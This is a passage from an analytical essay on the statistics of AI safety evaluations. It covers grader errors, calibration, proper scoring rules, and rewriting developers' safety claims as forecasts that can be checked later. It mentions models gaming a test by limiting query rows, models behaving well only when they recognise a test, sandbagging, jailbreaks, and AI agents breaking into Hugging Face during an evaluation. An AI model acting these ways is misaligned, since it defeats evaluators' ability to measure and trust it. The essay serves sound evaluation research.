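Even a correctly calculated interval can mislead if the graders are wrong or the test doesn't resemble real use. The table shows how much five possible errors could matter for a model that passes all 300 trials. The assumptions are illustrative, and each row shows the effect of one error alone.

| Source of error | Assumption | What the perfect score still allows |
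|---|---|---|
| Grader mistakes | The grader misses half of all failures | A failure rate of 2.0% |
| Weak capability elicitation | Attackers make 100 independent attempts, where the testers made one | A 63% chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises 240 requests as tests and behaves well on all of them | A failure rate of 4.9% on requests it does not recognise |
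| Unrepresentative prompts | The test omits a type of request that makes up 10% of real use | A failure rate of 10.9% overall |
| A changed model | The released version differs in unknown ways | Any failure rate |

Developers often use another AI model to grade tests. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a test of AI data analysts in which a newer model appeared to beat its predecessor by nine points. Marius Buleandra of Anthropic then read the transcripts and found that the newer model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which cast doubt on the gain. A larger test would have produced a smaller margin of error around the same misleading gain. In an older post on evaluation problems, Anthropic described models that scored a perfect zero for bias because they were not answering the questions.

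Graders' errors are among the easier ones to correct, because testers can compare a sample of verdicts with those of human experts. Anthropic asks for this in guidance linked to its wellbeing research grants, and suggests grading with a different model from the one being tested. The check is harder when the grader reports no failures, because a random sample of its verdicts will contain few or no real failures and reveal little about how many it misses. Testers would need to add some known failures and see whether the grader catches them.

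Capability elicitation is evaluators' effort to get a model to show the most it can do. If they make too little effort, they will take the results of a poor test as evidence that the model is harmless. The international guidance cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which larger budgets produced higher success rates on cybersecurity tasks. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, argued in an older post that evaluators could hardly make confident statements about a model's maximum abilities with the techniques then available.

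Better elicitation can also widen the statistical margin. If evaluators adjust their prompts on the same questions they report, they may find prompts that work only on those questions. The International Network therefore suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final result. For a set of 300, that leaves 60 to 90 questions, and a perfect score on those has an upper bound of 3.3% to 4.9%. A reader who judges tests by their margins would prefer a test that reused all 300 questions, even though its result is less trustworthy.

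METR objected that evaluation awareness weakened the evidence about Opus 4.6, and extra trials do not reduce this kind of error. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, a thousand more tests that it recognises will repeat the same error. The international guidance tells evaluators to report when a model mentions that it is being tested and to discuss how this might affect the results. It adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers do not yet have an established way to measure how often this happens. Testers therefore cannot fill in the 240 in the table from their transcripts alone.

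Statistical patterns may expose some of this behaviour. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with a method that estimates the properties of each test item and each model. They could detect "naive" sandbagging, crude attempts by a model to hide what it can do. But a model that behaved consistently well on every test it recognised might leave no odd pattern.

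The same study gives reason to worry about unrepresentative prompts. Three factors (how strictly models refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context) explained most of the differences between models across the eight benchmarks. Good results on all eight are therefore much less than eight independent pieces of evidence, and the benchmarks together could still leave some dangers untested.

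Even a varied set of prompts may measure a different ability from the one claimed. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that can spot errors testers have added to published laboratory protocols. Spotting those errors is not direct evidence that the model could help someone work out why a real experiment failed. The two abilities may overlap, but developers need further evidence to infer the second from the first. NIST similarly complains that many evaluators do not state precisely what they measured.

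In Anthropic's own results, the rate of safe responses was 4.86 points higher on the consumer website, which has extra safety instructions, than in the basic test. That difference is more than six times the stated margin. The product was safer here than its test score implied, but the eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's filters made its products less safe than the company had assumed. Companies that host models can also change them without notice, for instance by storing their internal numbers less precisely to save memory. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their method could detect when a provider had replaced one model with another, so outsiders could check for some of these changes after a release.

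### Allowing for a flawed test

Testers can use some of these errors to correct the interval. If they know that a grader misses half of all failures, they can double the upper bound. Other errors leave them with a doubt about whether the test is evidence for the claim at all. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg dealt with this kind of doubt in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper prompted by arguments that a new particle accelerator could not destroy the Earth. They split the probability of a claim, X, according to whether the argument about it, A, is sound:

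P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

When the argument gives a very small probability, almost all of the total risk can come from the possibility that the argument is flawed, as it did with the 5% doubt in the earlier example of a developer's yearly risk. For example, a calculation might put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion but have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 when the calculation is flawed, the overall chance is about 1 in a million.

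For the safety test, X is the claim that the true failure rate is below 1%, and A is the assumption that the test represents real use. With the uniform prior, 300 trials without a failure gave a credence of 95% in X, given A. If the assessor is 90% sure of A, the first part of the formula is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. The second part adds between 0 and 10 percentage points, depending on what the assessor believes about the failure rate if the test is unrepresentative, so the overall credence is between about 86% and 96%. It can exceed 95% because an unrepresentative test may be harder than real use, as when OpenAI selects cases that earlier models handled badly.

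Small doubts about a test are enough to lower credence in it to 90%. An assessor who gives each of the five errors in the table an independent 2% chance of spoiling the result would be about 90% sure that none had. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the assessor could be almost certain of X given A, but the bottom of the range would rise only from 86% to 90%. At that point the developer would learn more by checking whether the test resembles real use than by running more trials.

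The formula is a basic rule of probability, so only the numbers that go into it are open to dispute. Nobody has measured the 90%, and the chance that X is true despite a flawed test is even harder to judge. That chance depends on the flaw, because a grader that misses a few failures weakens the claim much less than a model that recognises every test. An assessor might reasonably decline to publish a figure based on such guesses. But reporting the 95% alone, as a credence about real use, means assuming that the test is certainly representative, which is less defensible than guessing 90%.

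The uniform prior is also a guess, and safety engineers have developed conservative Bayesian methods for assessors who cannot justify a complete prior. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as a 50% credence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. The method then finds the most pessimistic prior that fits this belief. Here, it puts half the credence at exactly 0.1% and the other half just above 1%, where the claim is false but a perfect score is as likely as it can be. After 300 trials without a failure, the credence that the rate is no more than 1% is at least:

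(0.5 × 0.999³⁰⁰) / (0.5 × 0.999³⁰⁰ + 0.5 × 0.99³⁰⁰) = 94%

An assessor who began with a credence of 20% instead of 50% could claim only 79%. The uniform prior gives a higher figure than either because it puts most of the probability on high failure rates, which 300 successful trials easily rule out. These conservative figures still assume that the test represents real use. If both assessors have a 10% doubt about that, the lowest credences consistent with their beliefs fall to about 84% for the one who began at 50% and 71% for the one who began at 20%.

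## Calibration and scoring rules

When an assessor is 84% sure that a model's failure rate is below 1%, that figure is partly a guess, and a single outcome can't show whether it was a good one. But if the assessor states probabilities for many claims, and people later learn which claims were true, they can use a scoring rule to measure how good the probabilities were. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number.

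### Scores for probabilities and ranges

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability the assessor gave claim i, and xᵢ is 1 if the claim held and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. A claim given 90% scores 0.01 if it holds and 0.81 if it fails. An assessor who gives every claim 50% always scores 0.25.

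The logarithmic score uses the probability that the assessor gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Under the logarithmic score (using natural logs), a 90% claim receives a penalty of 0.11 if it is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. The penalty for a wrong claim rises to 4.61 at 99% confidence and is infinite at 100%. Under the Brier score, the penalty never exceeds 1.

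Published scores follow different conventions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reverse the signs so that higher scores are better, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that lower scores are better in most recent work. Brier's original formula also counts both the claim and its negation, which doubles the score.

Some safety statements give a range, such as a 95% interval for a failure rate. Gneiting and Raftery's interval score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing the true value:

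interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × miss

The range runs from l to u. The miss is the distance from the true value to the nearer end, or zero if the value falls inside the range. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each point of miss adds as much to the penalty as 40 points of width.

The penalty for missing can be large. Anthropic reported a rate of 94.67% safe responses, plus or minus 0.73 points. Suppose a reader had wrongly taken that margin as a 95% prediction interval for the rate on the company's consumer website, which was 99.53%. The interval is 1.46 points wide and misses by 4.13 points, so it scores about 167. A prediction of "between 90% and 100%" would have scored 10.

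Narrow intervals can score badly even when they contain the true value as often as they should. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 predictions of a quantity whose variability changed greatly over time. They compared three methods of constructing 95% intervals, and each method's intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals (3.79 wide on average) scored 10.64, while one with slightly wider intervals (4.00) scored 9.55, where lower is better. The first method's intervals shrank to a single point when the quantity was most variable. A developer would make the same mistake if it stated its narrowest ranges for the models it understood least.

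### Why an honest statement has the best expected score

Suppose an assessor has a credence of q in a claim and states a probability of p. By the assessor's own lights, the claim has a chance q of holding, which would cost (1 − p)², and a chance 1 − q of failing, which would cost p². The expected Brier score is therefore:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If an assessor believes an event has probability q but states p, their expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. Assessors therefore expect the best score when they state exactly what they believe, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic and interval scores are also proper.

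Absolute error, the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, looks like a simpler choice. Its expected value is:

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

If an assessor's credence q is above 50%, the expected error keeps falling as the stated probability p rises, so stating 100% always minimizes it. An assessor with a credence of 90% expects an error of 0.18 from saying 90% and only 0.10 from saying 100%. Developers who tried to do well on this score would state 100% confidence in every claim they thought more likely than not to be true.

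Even specialists have adopted improper rules by mistake. An international project that tests earthquake forecasts ranked them with a "parimutuel gambling score", under which forecasters bet against each other and share the winnings. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini et al., 2021) proved that this score is improper with three or more forecasters. If the others' probabilities are too high on average, a forecaster can expect a better score from stating a probability that is too low than from stating the true one. Ranking developers this way would encourage them to exaggerate how much their probabilities differ from each other's.

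A proper score also loses its advantage if the reward is not proportional to it. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes the football prediction tournaments of a university mathematics department. If only the winner gets a prize, a forecaster in second or third place near the end has the best chance of winning by stating extreme probabilities. MacKay, leading with a few games to go, submitted more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones. A regulator that excused developers from extra checks if their Brier score was below 0.05 would create similar temptations. A company may also care much more about its sales than about its score, which a scoring rule cannot change.

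### Calibration error, discrimination and the base rate

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

To calculate them, sort the claims into groups that received the same probability. For group k, let nₖ be the number of claims, pₖ the stated probability and oₖ the share that held. Let o be the share of all N claims that held. Then:

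calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × (pₖ − oₖ)²

discrimination = Σ (nₖ/N) × (oₖ − o)²

base-rate uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives an easier way to understand the parts. Replacing each stated probability with the share of claims in its group that proved true would improve the score by exactly the calibration error. Discrimination is how much better these corrected probabilities score than a forecast that gives every claim the same probability, the overall share of true claims. Base-rate uncertainty is the score of that simple forecast.

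Consider three teams that each document 20 claims, of which 18 hold.

| What the team states | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 20 claims | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 99% for all 20 claims | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0981 | 0.470 |
| 100% for 16 claims, which all hold, and 50% for four, of which two hold | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.139 |

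Readers can rely on the 90% team's figure as an average, because one in ten of its claims fails. But the team's probabilities don't indicate which claims are more likely to fail, so a company that wanted to add its own filters where the model was weakest couldn't use them to decide where to put the filters.

The 99% team misleads its readers, who would expect one wrong claim in a hundred and get one in ten. Its Brier score is only 9% worse than the 90% team's, but its logarithmic score is 44% worse. Readers who knew the team's record could correct for this by treating every "99%" as 90%.

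The team that uses both 100% and 50% gives readers the most information, because they know which four claims to check before relying on them. It would probably not look like the best team in a published document, because four claims at 50% look like an admission of ignorance. A reader who judged teams by how sure they sounded would choose the 99% team. The 16 claims stated at 100% all held, but this record does not justify saying 100%, because it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%, by the calculation used earlier for tests with perfect scores. If one of the 16 had failed, that team's Brier score would have doubled to 0.10 and its logarithmic score would have been infinite.

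### Calibration without knowledge

The 90% team could have been perfectly calibrated without examining any of the claims, as long as it knew that about nine in ten such claims usually hold. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a starker example, in which it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, and another says 50% every day. Both are well calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

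Forecasters do not even need to know the base rate to be well calibrated. In 1998 Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather, using only a record of how often rain followed each probability they stated. If it has rained too often after they said 60% and too rarely after they said 70%, they choose between the two at random, so that the errors cancel out over time. Foster and Hart conclude that people should test experts by their Brier score, not by calibration alone.

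Foster and Hart then ask whether forecasters with some expertise can become calibrated without losing it. Their method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that received the same forecast. If it rained on 40% of the earlier days when an expert said 70%, the next "70%" becomes 40%. In the long run, the new forecasts beat the expert's Brier score by at least the expert's calibration error. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating" the expert.

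The method uses only the way the expert sorts the days, so it works even if the expert never gives a number. A reader could therefore apply it to a developer's likelihood terms by counting how often the claims that the developer called "very unlikely" turned out true. But a few dozen claims are too few for Foster and Hart's guarantee to be useful. For a developer that uses five terms, the guarantee is that after t claims the corrected forecasts will score at most 5 × (ln t + 1)/t worse than the ideal correction, and that margin falls below 0.01 only after about 4,700 claims. A reader might need far fewer in practice, because the guarantee covers the worst possible sequence of outcomes.

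Correction also has a limit that more data cannot remove. In training material on weather forecasts, Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can always fix calibration but cannot improve discrimination. Readers can lower the 99% team's stated confidence to 90%, but doing so will not show them which two claims will fail.

### What twenty claims can show

Suppose assessors state 95% for 20 independent claims and three of them fail. They should have expected one failure, so they look overconfident. But even if the 95% was exactly right for every claim, three or more would fail about 7.5% of the time:

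1 − (0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ + 190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸) = 0.075

About one in 13 perfectly calibrated developers would have a record this bad by luck. Luck can also hide overconfidence. An assessor whose "95%" claims hold only 85% of the time still has about an 18% chance of no more than one failure in 20 claims.

Fifty claims would separate these cases much better. Six or more failures would occur about 4% of the time if the true success rate were 95%, and 78% of the time if it were 85%. At eight to sixteen headline verdicts a year, Anthropic would need three to six years to reach 50. Its verdicts are also not independent.

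Even a small sample can provide clear evidence of a large error when the stated confidence is very high. If the 99% team's figure had been right, it would have had two or more failures in 20 claims only 1.7% of the time, so its result is fairly strong evidence against that figure. A smaller error would be very hard to detect, because a team whose claims tended to hold 97% of the time would have no failures in 20 claims more than half the time.

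The parts of the Brier score are also unreliable in small samples. A perfectly calibrated team that said 90% for 20 claims would show an average calibration error of 0.0045 through luck alone, more than half of what the 99% team showed. If a team gave each of its 20 claims a different probability, every group would contain one claim, and the team would get a perfect discrimination score however bad its judgement was. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* describes a related bias, in which the same calculation overstates the benefit of correcting a forecaster's probabilities. Analysts can reduce these problems by grouping similar probabilities, such as everything from 80% to 90%, but Siegert points out that the three parts may then not add up exactly to the Brier score.

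### Rare failures

Many of the most important safety claims are about events that should almost never happen. Suppose the true probability of a failure is 1% and a developer states 0.01%, which is a hundred times too low. On average, the developer's Brier score will be worse than that of someone who states 1% by (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001. The average penalty under the logarithmic score is:

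0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) = 0.036

These penalties are on different scales, so they are easier to compare as percentages of the score a perfectly informed assessor would expect. The developer's error makes the expected Brier score about 1% worse and the expected logarithmic score about 65% worse.

The Brier score has this weakness because it depends on the absolute size of an error. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes that overestimates and underestimates of equal size receive the same penalty. A developer that stated 2%, twice the true probability, would do about as badly on average under the Brier score as the one that stated 0.01%. Under the logarithmic score, its expected penalty would be 0.003, less than a tenth of the other developer's. Serafini and colleagues note that when an event is unlikely, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier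 score than any forecast above twice the true probability.

If an event happens one time in ten, a forecast of 25% has a worse expected Brier score than a forecast of 0%. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson calls this absurd, because the 25% forecast is roughly right and the 0% forecast rules out something that happens quite often. He thinks this is reason enough to abandon the score. Jewson acknowledges that the argument appeals to intuition, and someone who cared only about the absolute size of errors could reject it. But people who rely on safety claims usually have good reason to accept it. They might take no precautions against a failure that a developer put at 0%, whereas a forecast of 25% would probably lead them to take more than they needed. Researchers in other fields have also chosen other scores for rare events. For example, *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves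 using convolutional neural networks* (2022) prefers a logarithmic score, partly because it is more sensitive to small probabilities.

Neither rule can reveal the developer's error until a failure happens. If the true probability is 1%, there is an 82% chance that 20 such claims will produce no failures. The developer that stated 0.01% would then score better under both rules than an honest rival that stated 1%.

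Even a sample of 10,000 can be too small to show which of two low probabilities is more accurate. Serafini and colleagues considered two forecasts for 10,000 cells on a map, one giving each cell a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake and the other a 1 in 3,000 chance. Using a confidence interval for the difference between the forecasts' scores, they could prefer the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells had an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than two did. Even if 1 in 1,000 were exactly right, they would prefer the higher forecast only about one time in five. Developers therefore can't show that their small probabilities are accurate by counting catastrophes, and will have to be scored on more common events that bear on the same risk.

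The logarithmic score has its own problem with rare events, because one failure that an assessor called impossible makes the score infinite. A scorer can prevent this by treating the probability given to the actual outcome as at least 0.1%, but *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI models to forecast events, shows that such a floor makes the score improper. This is serious for safety claims, because with a floor of 0.1%, any assessor whose credence in a failure is below about 0.27% gets the best expected score by stating zero. Treating every stated probability below 0.1% as exactly 0.1%, whether or not the failure happens, would keep the rule proper, but it would give the same score to someone who said 1 in 1,000 and someone who said 1 in a million.

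### Choosing a rule and pooling claims

The choice of rule can change which team scores better. Suppose a fourth team also documents 20 claims, of which 18 hold. It assigns 95% to the 18 that hold and to one that fails, and 0% to the other that fails. Its Brier score is 0.047, slightly better than the 0.05 of the team that used 100% and 50%. Its logarithmic score is 0.196, clearly worse than 0.139, because the logarithmic rule more heavily penalizes assigning 95% to a claim that fails.

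Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, explain when such reversals can occur. They prove that forecasts with almost no calibration error under the Brier score also have almost none under every other proper rule that limits its penalties, which the logarithmic score does not. No similar result holds for expertise, so one calibrated forecaster can beat another under one proper rule and lose under a different one. They also show that if forecasts are calibrated, people who take the best action for each stated probability will not find afterwards that they should have responded to any of those probabilities differently.

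The logarithmic score suits claims about rare and serious failures, where understating a probability is the main danger. The Brier score suits collections of more ordinary claims, because one bad miss cannot outweigh everything else. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, considers the logarithmic score's unlimited penalties a drawback in training too, since learners may lose motivation after one disastrous answer. Developers who publish each stated probability with its outcome don't have to choose between the scores, because readers can calculate both.

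Developers are harder to compare when their documents contain different claims. If the 90% team added 80 trivial claims at 100% and all of them held, its Brier score would fall from 0.09 to 0.018. Its discrimination would also rise slightly, from 0 to 0.0016, because it had separated the trivial claims from the real ones. But the team would know no more than before about the claims that matter. Gneiting and Raftery write that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations, and MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events.

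Forecasting websites face this problem because their users choose which questions to answer. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied forecasts on 441 questions from one such site, Good Judgment Open. They compared each Brier score with the average for the same question and divided the difference by the spread of scores on that question, so that forecasters gain nothing from choosing questions that everyone finds easy. To use this method for model documentation, several parties would have to give probabilities for the same claim. METR already records how far it agrees with each major claim in some of Anthropic's risk reports, so if both organisations gave probabilities, readers could compare their scores. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores adjusted against a reference forecast are generally improper, so these adjusted scores are better for comparing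 past records than for setting rewards.

Pooling several developers' claims into one record would provide a larger sample, but it can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose two developers each assign 80% confidence to 50 claims, and 45 of the first developer's claims hold but only 35 of the second's. The pooled record shows perfect calibration, since 80 of the 100 claims hold, even though the first developer was underconfident and the second overconfident. To interpret the confidence levels in either developer's next document, a reader would need that developer's own record.

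When claims about successive models from the same company are pooled, a developer could score well just by repeating its previous claims, because each new model often behaves much like the last. Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with the best simple alternative, which is often not the overall average. In Siegert's example of European summer temperature forecasts, the measured advantage of the forecasts fell from 0.079 to 0.043 when the alternative used the previous summer's temperature. The equivalent test for a developer is whether its stated probabilities score better than a forecast that the new model will behave exactly like its predecessor.

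## Safety claims that can later be checked

Calculating a Brier score for a set of claims requires deciding which of them turned out true. It is easy to check whether it rained, but two careful judges could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a model is "robust to jailbreaks". Forecasting methods can therefore help with model documentation only to the extent that developers can word their claims so that a judge can decide whether they are true.

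### What a claim needs before anyone can score it

Suppose a developer claims that its model rarely helps people carry out cyberattacks. To make this claim scoreable, the developer has to define an event, such as a response that contains working attack code. It also has to specify the population of uses, because the rate among security researchers will differ from the rate among all customers. The claim needs a time limit, since almost any failure will happen eventually, and a judge who can see the evidence. It also needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for what evidence, by what date, will count the claim as true or false. A good criterion covers foreseeable disruptions, for instance by leaving the claim unscored if the developer withdraws the model.

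The developer also has to state its probability before anyone knows the outcome. *Too soon to tell* illustrates the problem with adding numbers later. It comments on a comparison between intelligence reports and a prediction market run for US intelligence staff. Readers estimated the probabilities the reports implied, and their estimates correlated strongly with their own forecasts. The estimates may therefore have reflected the readers' opinions as much as the reports.

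METR complained that Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 contained few falsifiable predictions, and a standard form might be enough to produce more of them. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents that propose experiments to fill in a card with six fields, including a numerical target and a result that would count against the agent's explanation. The agents completed all six fields for 59 of 60 proposals, while none of the 60 proposals written without the card contained all six. But the card did not make the agents more accurate. They predicted the direction of an effect correctly 57.6% of the time with the card and 59.6% without it. Human assessors may respond differently, but a form can make errors visible without making anyone's beliefs more accurate.

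### Which published claims meet these conditions

Some statements in model documentation could almost be scored as forecasts already. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no "fallback", in which a safety filter hands the request to a weaker model. If Anthropic forecast this figure for the next three months, a judge with access to its session counts could check the forecast soon after that period ended. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a reader's summary of the system card, describes another safeguard that Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users were not notified when it limited the model's help with developing advanced AI, so outsiders could not count the cases.

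Other claims are vague, but a developer could fix them. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. A judge could settle that claim quickly if Anthropic had listed the tests that "overall" covers and the weight of each.

Claims about the level of risk are much harder to check. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Sonnet 5 as "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. A reader could find the mistake by comparing the two passages, but no event in the following months could have shown which rating was right.

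| Claim | What would settle it | When |
|---|---|---|
| More than 95% of Fable sessions have no fallback | A count of sessions | Soon |
| Astra resists jailbreaks better than earlier models | An outside test of both models | Soon |
| Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 | Results on an agreed list of tests | Soon |
| OpenAI's safeguards would have prevented a past break-in | A realistic replay | Only if someone runs the replay |
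| Mythos 5.1 cannot stand in for scarce weapons experts | A trial in which teams use it in place of experts on safe but similar work | Only if someone runs the trial |
| Catastrophic risk is "low" | Nothing short of many years of outcomes | Perhaps never |

A single card can contain dozens of smaller claims. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues studied the card that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025. Two annotators collected every statement about what the model could or could not do, or about a threat OpenAI had reduced. They settled disagreements with a third expert in about ten hours of meetings. The team identified 74 claims and inferred from them 22 requirements that OpenAI seemed to have set for the model.

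Nine of the 22 requirements, as the annotators worded them, compare GPT-5 with earlier models, for instance on how often it makes things up. Such comparisons are among the easiest claims to check, as long as the developer keeps the older model available. Other requirements were too vague to check. The one on fairness rested on a single bias test, and the card never defined fairness. On emotional dependency, OpenAI said it intended to do more research, which describes no measurable behaviour.

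About 50 independent claims would be enough to reveal moderate overconfidence, but these 74 are not independent. Khuu and colleagues found that 29 of them concerned chemical and biological capabilities, and that half the evidence on those capabilities concerned safeguards. If the safeguards proved weak, many of those claims would fail together. Seven claims also supported the same eight requirements. A scorer would have to group related claims before counting them.

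### Three statements rewritten

The rewritten forecasts below use invented probabilities, because the developers gave none.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's system card, repeats OpenAI's statement that Astra is "significantly more robust" than its "predecessors" to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. To make this claim scoreable, "predecessors" has to be replaced with a named model, and GPT-5.6 Sol is the obvious choice. "Significantly more robust" can then be defined as failing less than half as often as Sol. An outside tester should write the test prompts after the release, so that OpenAI cannot have trained Astra on them. The graders should not know which model gave which answer. If Sol fails on fewer than 20 of 1,000 prompts, the judge should void the question, because Astra could then easily have half as many failures by luck alone.

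This forecast concerns the average prompt, but one jailbreak that works on nearly every harmful request could do more damage than many isolated failures. OpenAI could separately forecast whether the tester will find such a jailbreak within 90 days.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI cited retrospective testing for its belief that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so a forecast based on this claim needs a substitute event. An evaluator could run the same agents against an isolated copy of the systems involved, with those safeguards switched on. The forecast must specify how often the safeguards have to succeed, because the agents may act differently each time. It is void if OpenAI can no longer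 restore the old models and safeguards.

Anthropic's overall risk rating has no direct equivalent that can later be checked, so the rewritten claim has to be about a more common event related to the same risk. Further incidents in cybersecurity evaluations are a natural choice, because earlier ones prompted Anthropic to raise the rating. Whoever checks the claim would need the company's full records and a search method fixed in advance.

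| Original statement | Scoreable forecast |
|---|---|
| "GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessors" | There is an 85% chance that Astra will give prohibited help less than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol when the UK's AI Security Institute tests both on 1,000 new jailbreak prompts within 90 days of Astra's release. |
| "our production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident" | If an outside evaluator replays the incident 100 times by 30 June 2027, there is a 90% chance that the safeguards of July 2026 will stop the agents in at least 95 runs. |
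| "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low" | There is an 80% chance that an outside reviewer will find no case between January and June 2027 in which an Anthropic model under evaluation entered a real computer system without permission. |

The forecast about unauthorised access is much narrower than the risk rating, so Anthropic would also need to say how the two are connected. Suppose its assessors put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and say they would raise this to 3 in 1,000 if the reviewer found a case and lower it to 0.5 in 1,000 otherwise. These figures are consistent with an 80% chance that the reviewer finds no case, because 0.2 × 0.003 + 0.8 × 0.0005 = 0.001. Readers would then know in advance how much an incident should change the company's estimate. They could use a record of such forecasts to test the 80% figure, but not the 3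 in 1,000.

### How researchers scored 1,514 intelligence forecasts

Intelligence agencies also write long reports on uncertain matters for readers who want a verdict. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for a Canadian government unit. The analysts gave their forecasts probabilities on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10 out of 10 in internal versions of their reports, written between March 2005 and December 2011, but the finished reports left these numbers out. In one forecast, the analysts gave a 1 in 10 chance ("very unlikely") that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

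Most of the judgements in the reports could not be scored. Of the 3,881 judgements, about a quarter explained past or current events and 15% were conditional, which left 2,315 plain forecasts. Of those, 1,943 gave numerical probabilities, and the rest used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert into numbers. Two experts from outside the division then worked out what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both judged. The outcome was clear for 1,562 forecasts. After a few more exclusions, Mandel and Barnes were left with 1,514, or 39% of all the judgements.

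The analysts' Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who always forecast the events' overall frequency. The calibration error was 0.016 and discrimination was 0.182. The analysts put 94% of the forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on difficult subjects and on those that mattered more to policymakers. The score remained good when Mandel and Barnes included forecasts they had excluded. It was 0.090 when they counted ambiguous outcomes as partial successes or failures, and 0.097 when they counted forecasts without numbers as 50%.

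Mandel and Barnes also tried correcting the underconfidence by replacing each probability with a more extreme one from the same scale. This reduced the typical calibration gap from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points, though they measured the improvement on the same forecasts they had used to choose the correction. The rule would be dangerous for safety claims because it turned every 10% into 0%.

In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) doubted that the scores showed unusual skill. More than half of the forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which suggested that the questions were easy, and 96% concerned events less than a year away. The experts had also rated each question's difficulty after the event, when the outcome can seem obvious. In a US government forecasting tournament with similar time limits, the best teams had achieved similar scores.

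Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested the objection on a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. They could score 2,013 of these by translating likelihood terms into numbers, and again found very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. The analysts did as well on the reports' key judgements as on forecasts in general, which makes it less likely that trivial forecasts produced the good scores. However, this does not show how the analysts would have done on questions as hard as those in other studies. Developers who want a meaningful record should have someone rate the difficulty of each claim before the outcome is known, or ask outsiders to forecast it too.

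### Warnings, hidden harm and rare events

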